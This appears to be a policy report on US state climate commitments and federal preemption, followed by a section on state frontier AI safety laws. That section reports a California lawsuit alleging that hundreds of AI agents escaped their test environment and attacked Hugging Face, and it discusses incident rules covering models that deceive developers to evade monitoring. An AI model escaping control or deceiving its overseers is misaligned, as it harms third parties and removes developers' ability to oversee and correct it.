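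New York lost two cases within a month. In the first, brought by West Virginia, 21 other states and several industry groups, Judge Brenda Sannes ruled against New York on 31 August 2026, mainly because of the Clean Air Act. She relied on *City of New York v. Chevron* (2021), in which the federal appeals court for New York and Vermont blocked the city's lawsuit against oil companies over climate damage. That court held that federal law governs pollution that crosses state or national borders, and that the Clean Air Act does not allow states to impose liability for it. New York argued that it was collecting money for past damage, not regulating emissions, but Sannes saw little difference between its law and the city's lawsuit.

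Foreign-affairs preemption played a smaller part in her decision. She held that it would stop New York from demanding money from foreign producers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *West Virginia v. James*.

The federal government's own suit produced a broader ruling on 23 September. Judge Kevin Castel agreed with Sannes about the Clean Air Act and also found field preemption, though only for the companies' activities abroad. He reasoned that New York was not addressing a traditional state responsibility, because global warming is a "uniquely international problem", and that the law intruded on federal power, because worldwide emissions are a subject of foreign policy. Gravel2Gavel, a legal blog, reported that he permanently barred New York from enforcing the law. New York appealed on 23 October, according to the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *United States v. New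 York*.

Castel required less proof of intrusion on foreign policy than Shubb, who wanted evidence that California had made diplomacy harder. Castel found the subject of New York's law largely sufficient. If higher courts prefer his approach, a linkage with a foreign government would be easier to challenge, since cooperation on global emissions is also a subject of foreign policy. New York's law was much more aggressive, however, because it would have billed companies for lawful activity in other countries, which California's agreement with Quebec does not do.

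Neither ruling threatens ordinary limits on emissions within a state. The Clean Air Act generally leaves states free to set stricter rules for their own factories and power plants, and the New York ruling concerned emissions outside the state.

Vermont's law is still in force. A federal judge heard arguments in March 2026 in the federal government's suit and one by business groups, but the Climate Litigation Database's *United States v. Vermont* listed no decision as of late November. Vermont and New York share a federal appeals court, so the judge must also follow *City of New York* unless a higher court changes the law, which makes the state's position difficult.

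The suits against Michigan and Hawaii were more unusual because neither state had passed a superfund law. Both were preparing to sue fossil fuel companies over climate change, and the Justice Department asked federal judges to stop them in advance. Hawaii sued several oil companies the day after the department filed its case. Michigan also sued, accusing companies of conspiring to delay the shift to renewable energy. Soon afterwards, in early 2026, Judge Jane Beckering dismissed the federal case against Michigan on procedural grounds. She did not decide whether federal law would displace the state's claims, according to JD Supra's *Michigan Federal Court Rejects Trump Administration Efforts to Quash Michigan State Action*.

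### Suncor v. Boulder County

The Supreme Court may soon settle much of this. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued Exxon Mobil and Suncor Energy under state law in 2018, seeking money for the local costs of climate change. Colorado's supreme court let the case go ahead in 2025, and the companies asked the US Supreme Court to stop it. The justices heard arguments on 5 October 2026. The Trump administration supported the companies (Thakore and Kim, 2026, *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case*).

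By early December the Court had not announced a decision. *The Supreme Court Splinters in an Important Climate Case* (Ford, 2026) reports that the argument gave no clear sign of which side would win. The result could determine the fate of more than two dozen similar lawsuits, according to *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026). It will also affect New York's appeal. If the justices endorse the reasoning of *City of New York*, the superfund laws will probably not survive. If they reject it, New York can ask its appeals court to reconsider.

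The justices might still decide the case without saying much about foreign policy, because the companies can win if the Clean Air Act, or the federal rules that judges once applied to interstate pollution, leaves no room for state claims. But former secretaries of state Mike Pompeo and James Baker, along with two other former officials, backed the companies' foreign-affairs argument in *Brief of Amici Curiae Senior Foreign Affairs Officials* (Pompeo, Baker and colleagues, 2026). If the justices adopted that argument, they would give *Zschernig* its first real support from the Supreme Court in decades.

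The states' supporters take some hope from *Hencely v. Fluor*. In April 2026, the Court held that federal law did not displace a soldier's state-law claims against a military contractor, even though war is clearly a federal matter. New York and environmental groups argued that the decision undercut the government's case, according to E&E News' *Enviros say Supreme Court decision boosts states’ ‘climate superfunds’*. New York's law still lost in both of the rulings that followed. But the decision is a reason not to assume that this Court will displace state law whenever a case touches on national security or foreign relations.

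### Can withdrawal itself displace state law?

In the New York cases, each side claimed that the US decision to leave the UN climate convention helped its case. New York argued that the federal government could no longer complain about interference with climate diplomacy it had given up. The appeals court in *City of New York* had mentioned the convention and the Paris Agreement in explaining why climate policy belonged to the federal government. With the country leaving both, New York said, the concerns behind that ruling were "no longer extant".

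The Justice Department replied that the withdrawal strengthened its case, E&E News reported. Business groups made a similar argument in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Combined Surreply in Support of Their Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). They described the exit as a considered judgment about the country's energy, economic and security interests, and said it deepened the conflict with New York's law. They also pointed out that administrations of both parties had long opposed international schemes requiring compensation for climate damage. That position did not depend on membership in the convention, so leaving could not weaken it.

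Castel rejected New York's argument without fully accepting the government's. He held that the planned withdrawal did not make emissions abroad "any less a matter" of American foreign policy. By that reasoning, New York would have lost whether the country stayed or left. His reasoning is a sensible answer to the field question, because the president and Congress keep their power over foreign affairs when they leave a treaty. But it does not show that leaving a treaty creates a new rule that states must obey.

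The best argument for treating withdrawal as a policy is that refusing a commitment is as much a decision as making one. Courts already accept something similar under the Clean Air Act. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, the basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. New York argued that the federal government had left the field to the states. Both judges who considered this argument rejected it, because Congress had let the agency decide whether to regulate, and that included deciding not to.

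That comparison does not hold when a president withdraws the country from the Paris Agreement. Congress gave the EPA power over air pollution, but it has never given the president power to decide whether states may cut their emissions. The agreement also imposed no duty on the states that withdrawal could reverse. Withdrawal freed the federal government from certain obligations to other countries. A state that lowers its emissions afterwards does not return the country to the agreement or stop the president from staying out.

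*Medellín* also suggests that a president cannot stop a state from voluntarily doing what an international agreement asked simply by abandoning the agreement. Bush could not make Texas obey an international ruling, even though the ruling legally bound the United States and he had good diplomatic reasons to enforce it. The situations differ because Bush was giving orders to state courts about criminal convictions, but both depend on whether a president can change domestic law without Congress.

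The government's policy has also changed since Shubb's ruling. In 2017 Trump said he wanted a better deal, so the government could claim that California was weakening its bargaining position. That claim is harder to make now that he is leaving the convention under which countries bargain. Officials now say that state climate laws harm national security by raising the cost of energy. Landau's declaration makes this a clearer policy than a vague plan to negotiate. But the same argument would apply to a great many other state laws that raise energy costs, including ordinary limits on pollution and some taxes. A court would probably want more than an official's statement before overriding all of them.

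Withdrawal alone is therefore unlikely to override a state's limits on its own emissions. It poses a greater risk to laws that reach abroad or depend on a foreign partner, because a judge may already doubt that they concern a traditional state responsibility. A president who wanted to stop those laws would have a stronger legal case with an act of Congress or a new international agreement on the same subject. California accepted in 2020 that a future treaty would displace any inconsistent state laws.

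## What has ended or weakened state commitments?

Most of the state climate commitments that failed after 2017 did so because of in-state causes, such as a new governor, a budget deal or rising electricity bills. The main exception is California's vehicle rules, which Congress blocked in 2025. Neither US exit from the Paris Agreement ended any of these commitments by itself. Laws have generally lasted longer than pledges and governors' orders, but legislatures have weakened their own laws, and one governor took his state out of a carbon market that the law required it to join.

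### Congress cancels California's vehicle waivers

States depend on federal permission more for vehicles than for almost any other source of emissions. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own standards for new vehicles, but California can if the EPA grants it a waiver, and other states may then copy its rules. The EPA must grant the waiver except in limited circumstances. It has granted more than 75 over half a century, under presidents of both parties, according to *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

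In 2025 Congress cancelled three waivers that the Biden administration had granted. The most important covered a rule requiring electric vehicles to make up 35 per cent of new cars sold in California in 2026 and 100 per cent in 2035, according to Jones Day (2025). The second covered similar requirements for trucks, and the third limits on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog.

Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which lets both houses reject a recent federal rule by simple majority, so supporters did not need the 60 Senate votes that most bills require. Trump signed the three resolutions on 12 June 2025. The act also bars an agency from reissuing a rejected rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it, so a later president may be unable to restore the waivers without Congress.

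California and ten other states sued the same day. They argue that a waiver is a decision on one state's request, not a rule, and that the EPA relabelled the waivers as rules so that Congress could use the faster procedure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate parliamentarian had concluded that the act did not cover these waivers, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *California v. United States*.

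The states have a good argument about the meaning of "rule", but they may struggle to get a court to act on it. The U.S. House of Representatives answered that the Constitution lets Congress set its own procedures, and judges are usually reluctant to treat the way Congress voted on a law as grounds for overturning it. At a hearing in February 2026, the judge said some of the states' claims faced "a significant challenge", according to *Calif. EV Waiver Fight Faces 'Significant' Hurdles, Judge Says* (Atkins, 2026). The Climate Litigation Database lists no decision yet on the government's request to dismiss the case.

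The EPA tried the same method again in June 2026, when it relabelled and sent to Congress four more waivers, for cars and small engines such as those in lawnmowers. In July it added two for ships in port and harbour craft. This time California sued before Congress had voted. On 2 September Judge Beryl Howell in Washington called the tactic "gamesmanship" and ordered the agency to withdraw or correct the new labels. The administration appealed within two weeks, and in November the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court to overturn her ruling (Shepardson, 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). Howell's order protects the six newer waivers but does not restore the three that Congress cancelled in 2025.

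The 2025 resolutions probably did more harm to state climate policy than either US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. Transport is the largest source of emissions in the U.S. Climate Alliance's member states, and each resolution blocked a rule in California and in every state that had copied it. California had written its commitment into law, but the resolutions could still block these rules because they required federal permission.

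### The loss of federal money

Congress also withdrew much of the money that states had been counting on. A budget law that Trump signed in July 2025 ended the tax credit of up to $7,500 for new electric cars that September and scheduled subsidies for wind and solar farms to end sooner.

The federal rollbacks didn't force any state to change its targets, but E3's modelling suggests that they made the targets harder to reach. The lost money also gave state politicians a reason to slow down. New York's justifications for delaying its climate targets in 2026 included "a full-on assault on renewables and the tax incentives" by Washington, according to ESG Today's *New York Governor Signs Law Pushing Back State Climate Goals*.

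### Ontario leaves the shared carbon market

Ontario linked its carbon market with those of California and Quebec on 1 January 2018 and took part in two joint auctions. The Progressive Conservatives, whose leader, Doug Ford, had promised to scrap the market, won the provincial election on 7 June. Ford's cabinet revoked the main regulation on 3 July, and the legislature repealed the underlying law that autumn. Ontario gave its partners none of the notice their agreement asked for.

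California and Quebec blocked transfers to and from Ontario accounts soon after Ford confirmed his plans, leaving Ontario companies with allowances they no longer needed and could not sell in the other two markets. Ontario had raised nearly C$3 billion by auctioning allowances, but it cancelled them and gave most holders no compensation. Koch Supply & Trading, an American firm that had bought about $30 million of allowances at the May auction, sought damages from Canada under the North American Free Trade Agreement. A tribunal dismissed the claim in 2024 because it did not consider the allowances an investment protected by the agreement.

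After Ontario ended its cap, companies in California and Quebec could still use the Ontario allowances they already held. This was fair to the buyers, but it permitted emissions that Ontario's cap no longer offset. California and Quebec later retired about 13 million of their own allowances to cover the difference.

The market survived Ontario's exit fairly easily, partly because Ontario had belonged to it for only six months. But the exit weakens the idea that trading makes a climate policy too costly to abandon. Leaving was expensive, but companies bore most of the cost, not the government that chose to leave. Ford also had a legislative majority, as Canadian premiers often do, so one election gave his party the power to revoke the regulation and repeal the law. A new American governor, by contrast, often faces a legislature controlled by the other party.

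### Virginia leaves and returns

Virginia's governor temporarily bypassed the legislature to take the state out of the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), the eastern states' carbon market for power stations. A 2020 law passed by the Democratic legislature required Virginia to take part, and it joined in 2021, according to Cardinal News (2024). Within an hour of becoming governor in January 2022, Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, signed an order signalling that he intended to leave. A bill to leave failed that year, so he turned to the State Air Pollution Control Board, which voted 4–3 along party lines to repeal the RGGI regulation, according to Information Charlottesville's *Judge rules Youngkin’s withdrawal from RGGI was unlawful* (2024). Virginia left at the end of 2023.

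In November 2024, Judge Randall Lowe ruled that only the legislature could repeal Virginia's Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) regulation and that the state's exit from the program was "unlawful and without effect". Graham reported in *Floyd County court suspends earlier ruling against state in RGGI case* that the court suspended the ruling while the state appealed, so the exit remained in effect. The appeal continued until Democrats won the 2025 elections and the new attorney general dropped it.

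Governor Abigail Spanberger signed a budget law in February 2026 directing state agencies to rejoin RGGI, and in April she signed another requiring membership, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Governor Signs Law to Rejoin State Cap-and-Trade Pact* (2026). Virginia returned on 1 July, joining ten other states, with 11.48 million allowances for the second half of the year (RGGI (2026)). It had been out for two and a half years, after an exit that a judge found illegal.

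Emissions from Virginia's power stations fell from 32.7 million tons in 2020 to 25.5 million in 2023, then rose to 33.3 million in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *Virginia’s Long-Awaited Return to RGGI Comes With New Challenges*. These figures probably overstate RGGI's effect, because some generation appears to have moved to states outside the market, such as Ohio. New data centres have also raised demand for power.

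Before Virginia left the regional carbon market, Dominion Energy, the state's main utility, added about $4.43 a month to a typical household bill for allowances. In June 2026 it proposed adding about $13, according to VPM's *Virginia rejoins regional carbon emissions marketplace* (2026). Legislators responded by reserving 45 per cent of auction revenue for bill credits for households and small businesses, which leaves less for flood protection and home insulation.

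The credits may still make the programme harder to abandon, because voters would notice if they disappeared from their bills. Voters are unlikely to defend spending that has not reached them. Virginia raised nearly $830 million during its first membership, but in July 2026 the state housing department told Inside Climate News that about $342 million of the $474 million meant for energy efficiency was still unspent.

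Virginia's return also disrupted the market for other members. After the state approved its allowance budget, the price of RGGI allowances for later delivery rose by more than 83 per cent in three weeks, according to the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, reportedly because traders expected a shortage.

### Pennsylvania gives up before it starts

Pennsylvania abandoned RGGI without taking part in an auction. Governor Tom Wolf, a Democrat, told regulators in 2019 to write a rule for joining, and they finished it in 2022. A court quickly put the rule on hold. In 2023 the court held that the rule was an unconstitutional tax because the legislature had not authorised it (K&L Gates (2025)). Wolf's administration had called the cost of allowances a fee, which regulators could collect under an existing air pollution law, according to The Allegheny Front.

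Wolf's successor, Josh Shapiro, also a Democrat, appealed, and the state supreme court heard arguments in May 2025. That November, before the court decided the case, he agreed to repeal the rule as part of a deal with House Democrats and Senate Republicans that ended a 135-day budget impasse, according to NRDC's *Unprecedented*. Shapiro said Senate Republicans had used RGGI "as an excuse to stall substantive conversations about energy", Inside Climate News reported in *Pennsylvania to Leave RGGI as Part of an Overdue Budget Deal*.

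Judges in Virginia and Pennsylvania said the decision belonged to the legislature. This helped the programme's supporters in Virginia, where the legislature had voted to join, but hurt them in Pennsylvania, where it never had. Pennsylvania appears to have stayed in the U.S. Climate Alliance, which had 24 governors both before and after the repeal. Shapiro could give up the rule without breaking the alliance's pledge because the pledge did not require it.

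### New York delays its climate law

New York's 2019 climate law had firmer support in the legislature. It required the state to cut emissions from 1990 levels by 40 per cent by 2030 and 85 per cent by 2050. Regulators had until the end of 2024 to issue the rules needed to meet those targets, but missed that deadline. Environmental groups sued, and in late 2025 a state court ordered the regulators to issue the rules by early 2026 unless the legislature changed the law.

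New York's legislature changed the state's climate law in the budget that Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated in May 2026. It replaced the 2030 target with one of 60 per cent by 2040 and kept the 2050 target (Ballotpedia, 2026). Regulators now have until the end of 2028 to issue their rules (Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, *New York State Amends the Climate Leadership and Community Protection Act*, 2026). The amendments also changed how the state compares methane with carbon dioxide. The new target applies only to the "maximum extent feasible and cost-effective" (Tullis and Hughes, *Budget adds funds for environmental work, along with climate law delay*, 2026), which gives future officials a defence if they miss it.

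*NY governor* (Colman, 2026) reports that Hochul rejected criticism of her record and pointed to the state's solar power, a major new transmission line and her plans for nuclear power. The long-term goal is intact, but a 2050 target requires little of officials now in office unless regulators write rules to meet it, and the delay removed the pressure to write them soon. New York, one of the Alliance's three founders, now has no legal limit on its total emissions for 2030, the year by which the Alliance has promised to halve its members' emissions.

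Because the state's promise was in a statute, residents could go to court when the state broke it, which nobody could do over the Alliance's pledge. But politicians responded to the court's order by weakening the law rather than adopting costly rules.

### Companies go quiet

Corporate retreats are harder to trace because a company can stop acting on a pledge without formally withdrawing, and America Is All In's membership total doesn't show how many members are still active. The coalition no longer has a business leader among its co-chairs, but this is only weak evidence that businesses have lost interest, since Lisa Jackson, who filled that role, has since retired from Apple.

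The banks retreated more openly. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group separate from America Is All In, required members to set and publish targets for the emissions they financed. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, just before Trump returned to office, and the group closed in October 2025. Republican officials had accused such groups of breaking antitrust law by coordinating against fossil fuel companies.

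America Is All In asks much less of its members, so a nervous company has little reason to attract attention by leaving.

### What survived

California's carbon market has survived the most tests. Arnold Schwarzenegger, a Republican, signed the underlying law in 2006, and two Democratic governors have since kept it. In 2010 oil companies backed a ballot measure to suspend the law until unemployment fell, and about 60 per cent of voters rejected it. The legislature extended the market to 2030 in July 2017, weeks after Trump announced the first exit from Paris. The two-thirds majority, which included eight Republicans, protected the market from the kind of tax challenge that later stopped Pennsylvania's rule. In September 2025, during the second exit, Governor Newsom signed a further extension to 2045.

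Quebec's commitment has been just as durable. The province signed its 2013 agreement with California under the Parti Québécois, and later Liberal and then Coalition Avenir Québec governments kept the link.

New Republican governors withdrew Montana from the U.S. Climate Alliance in 2021 and Nevada in 2023, and neither needed the legislature's approval. Other pledges have survived a change of party. Massachusetts stayed in the alliance when a Democrat replaced its Republican governor in 2023, and Vermont has belonged under a Republican since 2017.

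### How the forms of promise compare

| Form | What happened | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Montana and Nevada left the Alliance | A new governor's decision |
| Governor's order | Pennsylvania's RGGI rule never took effect | A court ruling, then a budget deal |
| MOU | California signed a new one with China under a later governor | No clear case of an early exit |
| Statute | New York delayed its targets | A vote of the legislature |
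| Statute with a market | Ontario left, and Virginia left for a time | A new majority in Ontario, a governor and a state board in Virginia |

State commitments seem to last longer when more people have to agree to end them. A governor can drop a pledge alone, but repealing a statute normally takes a majority in each house and the governor's signature. State rules that need federal permission can also be undone at the federal level, and Congress used that requirement against California's vehicle rules. The evidence doesn't support a firm ranking of commitments by durability, because there are only a handful of cases and the states that pass climate laws are also the ones where voters support them most.

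Attaching a carbon market to a state commitment helps it last under certain conditions. Over more than a decade, California's market has raised revenue for the state and companies have accumulated allowances, giving both a reason to support it. Some large emitters also prefer it to stricter direct regulation. Ontario's market was too new to have gained much of this support, and in Virginia the cost appeared on household bills while much of the money remained unspent.

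Memorandums of understanding (MOUs) are the hardest commitments to judge, because a governor who didn't want one to continue could stop sending staff to the meetings while the document remained formally in force. California Governor Jerry Brown signed an MOU on climate with China's main economic planning agency in 2013, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed a new one with it in 2023. The relationship outlasted Brown's time in office, but both men were Democrats who wanted it to continue.

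### California's next governor

California's MOUs will soon come under another new governor. On 3 November 2026 voters elected Xavier Becerra, a Democrat, to succeed Newsom in January (Kuang, 2026, *It’s official*). He beat the Republican Steve Hilton in a race that centred on the cost of living, housing, energy policy and relations with Washington, according to CBS News (2026).

*Taxes, healthcare and the death penalty* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Becerra made few policy commitments during the campaign. He vowed that the state would remain a chief antagonist of Trump, according to KPBS's *Democrat Xavier Becerra advances to general election in race for California governor* (2026). That vow is weak evidence of whether he will spend money and staff time on Newsom's agreements with Britain, Denmark or Chile. His past is a better guide, since he was California's attorney general when the state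 defended its carbon market link with Quebec against the first Trump administration. Environmental groups also seem confident. Magavern (2026) wrote in *A green election for the Golden State* that the state's environmental community had "hit a home run" in the elections.

Becerra will take office facing wildfire costs and federal cuts to healthcare, which will compete with climate programmes for money.

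## What do state AI safety laws require, and how do they use international standards?

California, New York and Illinois require the companies that train the most powerful AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. The three laws share most of their wording, although the states never agreed to coordinate. Developers must explain how they use international standards, but no state requires them to adopt one. A developer can meet some of its duties by following federal rules that the state has approved, but none of the three laws lets it do so by following a foreign government's rules.

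### Who the laws cover

Governor Newsom signed the first of these laws, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in September 2025. New York enacted its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and rewrote it in March 2026 through the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also called SB 315, became law in July 2026.

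All three laws apply to frontier AI developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations, including any later training that builds on an earlier model. The heavier duties apply only to large developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Frontier developers below that revenue threshold must report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but they do not need a safety plan.

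According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws apply to any company whose models are available to users in the three states, wherever it is based, which in practice means every major frontier developer. The states would find it much harder to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no American offices. The firm also reports that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

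The laws concern catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or faked videos.

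### What developers must do

A large developer must write and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

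None of the laws sets a maximum level of risk or lets a regulator block a release. Each company writes its own rules, and the state can penalise it for breaking them. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois law, pointed out that a company could follow all of its own rules and still release something risky (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

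A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state, normally every three months, a confidential summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally. False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

The laws differ mostly in how quickly developers must report and who checks their work:

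| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Not in this law | Yes |
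| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The attorney general brings the penalty cases in all three states. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, the minimum revenue for a large developer.

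The reporting duty is also narrow, despite its short deadlines. It covers four kinds of critical safety incident. Two require a death or bodily injury, caused either by an outsider stealing or tampering with a model or by the developer losing control of it. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Only the fourth covers a near miss, in which a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model could therefore break into another company's computers and do expensive damage without its developer having to report it.

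California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. The 72-hour period in New York and Illinois can begin earlier, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under either rule, the period will start late if the developer monitors its models poorly.

### The Illinois audit

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and its report must include any material failure to comply and an assessment of the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

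TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection has some force, since AI safety has nothing like the settled rules that accountants use. But auditors mainly judge whether a company followed the law and its own framework, which is easier than judging whether a model is safe. The audits will be more useful if the frameworks make specific promises that an auditor can test, such as running a named set of experiments before each release, rather than vague ones, such as taking risk seriously.

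### How the laws came to match

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California's law was finished. The original version was quite different from the final law, covering models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and allowing larger fines. Governor Hochul negotiated changes with the legislature and signed the bill on 19 December with a memo recording their deal. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces the memo. Legislators introduced the promised amendment in January, and she signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

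The amendment replaced much of the act with California's text. New York's findings even repeat the phrase "wildfire forecasting and prevention" from California's list of AI's benefits, although wildfire is a much smaller problem in New York. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York kept its 72-hour deadline but dropped the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts.

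New York's governor reached the deal with the state's own legislators. They made no promises to California, which made no changes in return. Each state can repeal its law without the other's permission, so the arrangement has almost none of the signs of a compact that the Supreme Court listed in *Northeast Bancorp*.

Illinois used the same template for SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, although they would have preferred a federal law. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a state senate committee in April 2026 that aligned laws in Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". The bill passed the House unanimously, and five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Dougherty reports that lawmakers estimate the three states have about 20 per cent of the US population but 40 per cent of its AI market.

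A common template saves developers money and lets one state raise the standard for the others. A company that already reports to New York and Illinois within 72 hours has little reason to spend 15 days preparing the same report for California. Illinois requires companies to publish the audit summary on their websites, where Californians can read it too. These effects depend on the laws remaining in force, and the Trump administration opposes state regulation of AI developers.

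### Enforcement so far

Only California's law is in force, so there is little enforcement to judge. The main case against a frontier developer began on 16 November 2026, when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. It alleges that hundreds of AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked the platform for about two and a half days. OpenAI has said it learned of this only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

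Bonta had already opened an investigation and, at the end of September, subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). His suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigators, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

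The front page of the complaint cites California's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The unfair competition law lets the state sue over conduct that breaks other laws, so the case could still involve SB 53. But relying on the older laws makes sense because of how SB 53 defines a critical safety incident. Nobody has reported deaths or injuries from the attack, so Bonta would have to prove that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a higher risk of catastrophe. The older laws require neither injury nor deception, and they let him ask a judge to order changes at OpenAI, whereas the main remedy in SB 53 is a fine.

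The public cannot yet tell how many incidents developers have reported under SB 53. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish anonymised totals until January 2027. New York's first totals are due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

### A duty to explain, not to adopt

The first item every framework must cover is how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The wording is nearly identical in all three states, except that New York requires this "in detail". This requirement is the state laws' most direct link to anything agreed outside the United States.

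The laws do not specify which international standards matter, and they do not require developers to follow any of them. A developer could probably comply by explaining that it had looked at the available standards and found them unsuitable.

The duty becomes stronger if a developer commits to following a standard. All three laws penalise a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. If that framework says the developer will test every new model according to a particular international standard, skipping the test would break state law, even though the standard itself is voluntary. Lying about it would be a second violation. A state can therefore enforce an international standard without adopting it. But the developer can later remove the commitment, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

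California also uses international standards to keep its law up to date. From January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider the thresholds in international standards and federal rules. If the federal government has adopted a definition in a law or regulation, the department "shall align" with it as far as the purposes of SB 53 allow, but it has no such duty to align with international standards. Only the legislature can change the law.

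### Equivalence provisions recognise only federal rules

Each law also has an equivalence provision, which lets a developer meet a state duty by complying with an outside standard that the state has recognised. The process has three steps:

1. The state agency designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting incidents are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.
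2. A developer tells the agency that it will follow the federal rule.
3. The state then treats the developer as compliant for as long as it does so. If it breaks the federal rule, it has also broken state law.

The third step means a state could enforce federal guidance that is voluntary under federal law. A developer could face a state penalty if it chose to rely on the guidance and then did not follow it.

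California and New York let a federal rule replace only their incident reporting requirements, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). New York also requires a copy of whatever the developer sends to federal authorities. Illinois lets a federal rule replace its framework and audit requirements as well, but only if that rule includes independent audits. Illinois's agency must designate any rules that qualify, while the agencies in California and New York may choose not to.

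All three provisions are limited to federal documents, so a treaty, a European regulation or an international body's standard cannot qualify on its own, however strict it is. It could count only if Congress or a federal agency first put it into a federal document. If the federal government abandoned an international commitment on AI, a developer would get no credit under these provisions for continuing to honour it.

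### OpenAI asks California to accept the European code

OpenAI had asked for something broader on 11 August 2025, while the legislature was still working on SB 53. In a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), its head of global affairs proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had recently announced that it would sign the code and was already working with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation on testing its models.

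The EU completed the code on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright and safety, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act binds developers who offer models in Europe whether or not they sign, and the code gives them an accepted way to show they comply. The safety chapter is for the most capable models. The Act presumes a model is one of these if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

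Signatories to the safety chapter agree to do the following:

- They write a safety framework and assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation of people.
- They set criteria in advance for how much risk is acceptable, and do not release a model that fails them.
- They let independent outside experts test the model, with some exceptions.
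- They send a report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.
- They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The EU's code is stricter than SB 53 in several ways, especially on outside testing and on deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Lehane reasonably argued that California would gain little by making companies do similar work twice. He also argued that frameworks like the EU's code and the federal center allowed testing that no state could do, including tests that require sensitive information and national security expertise.

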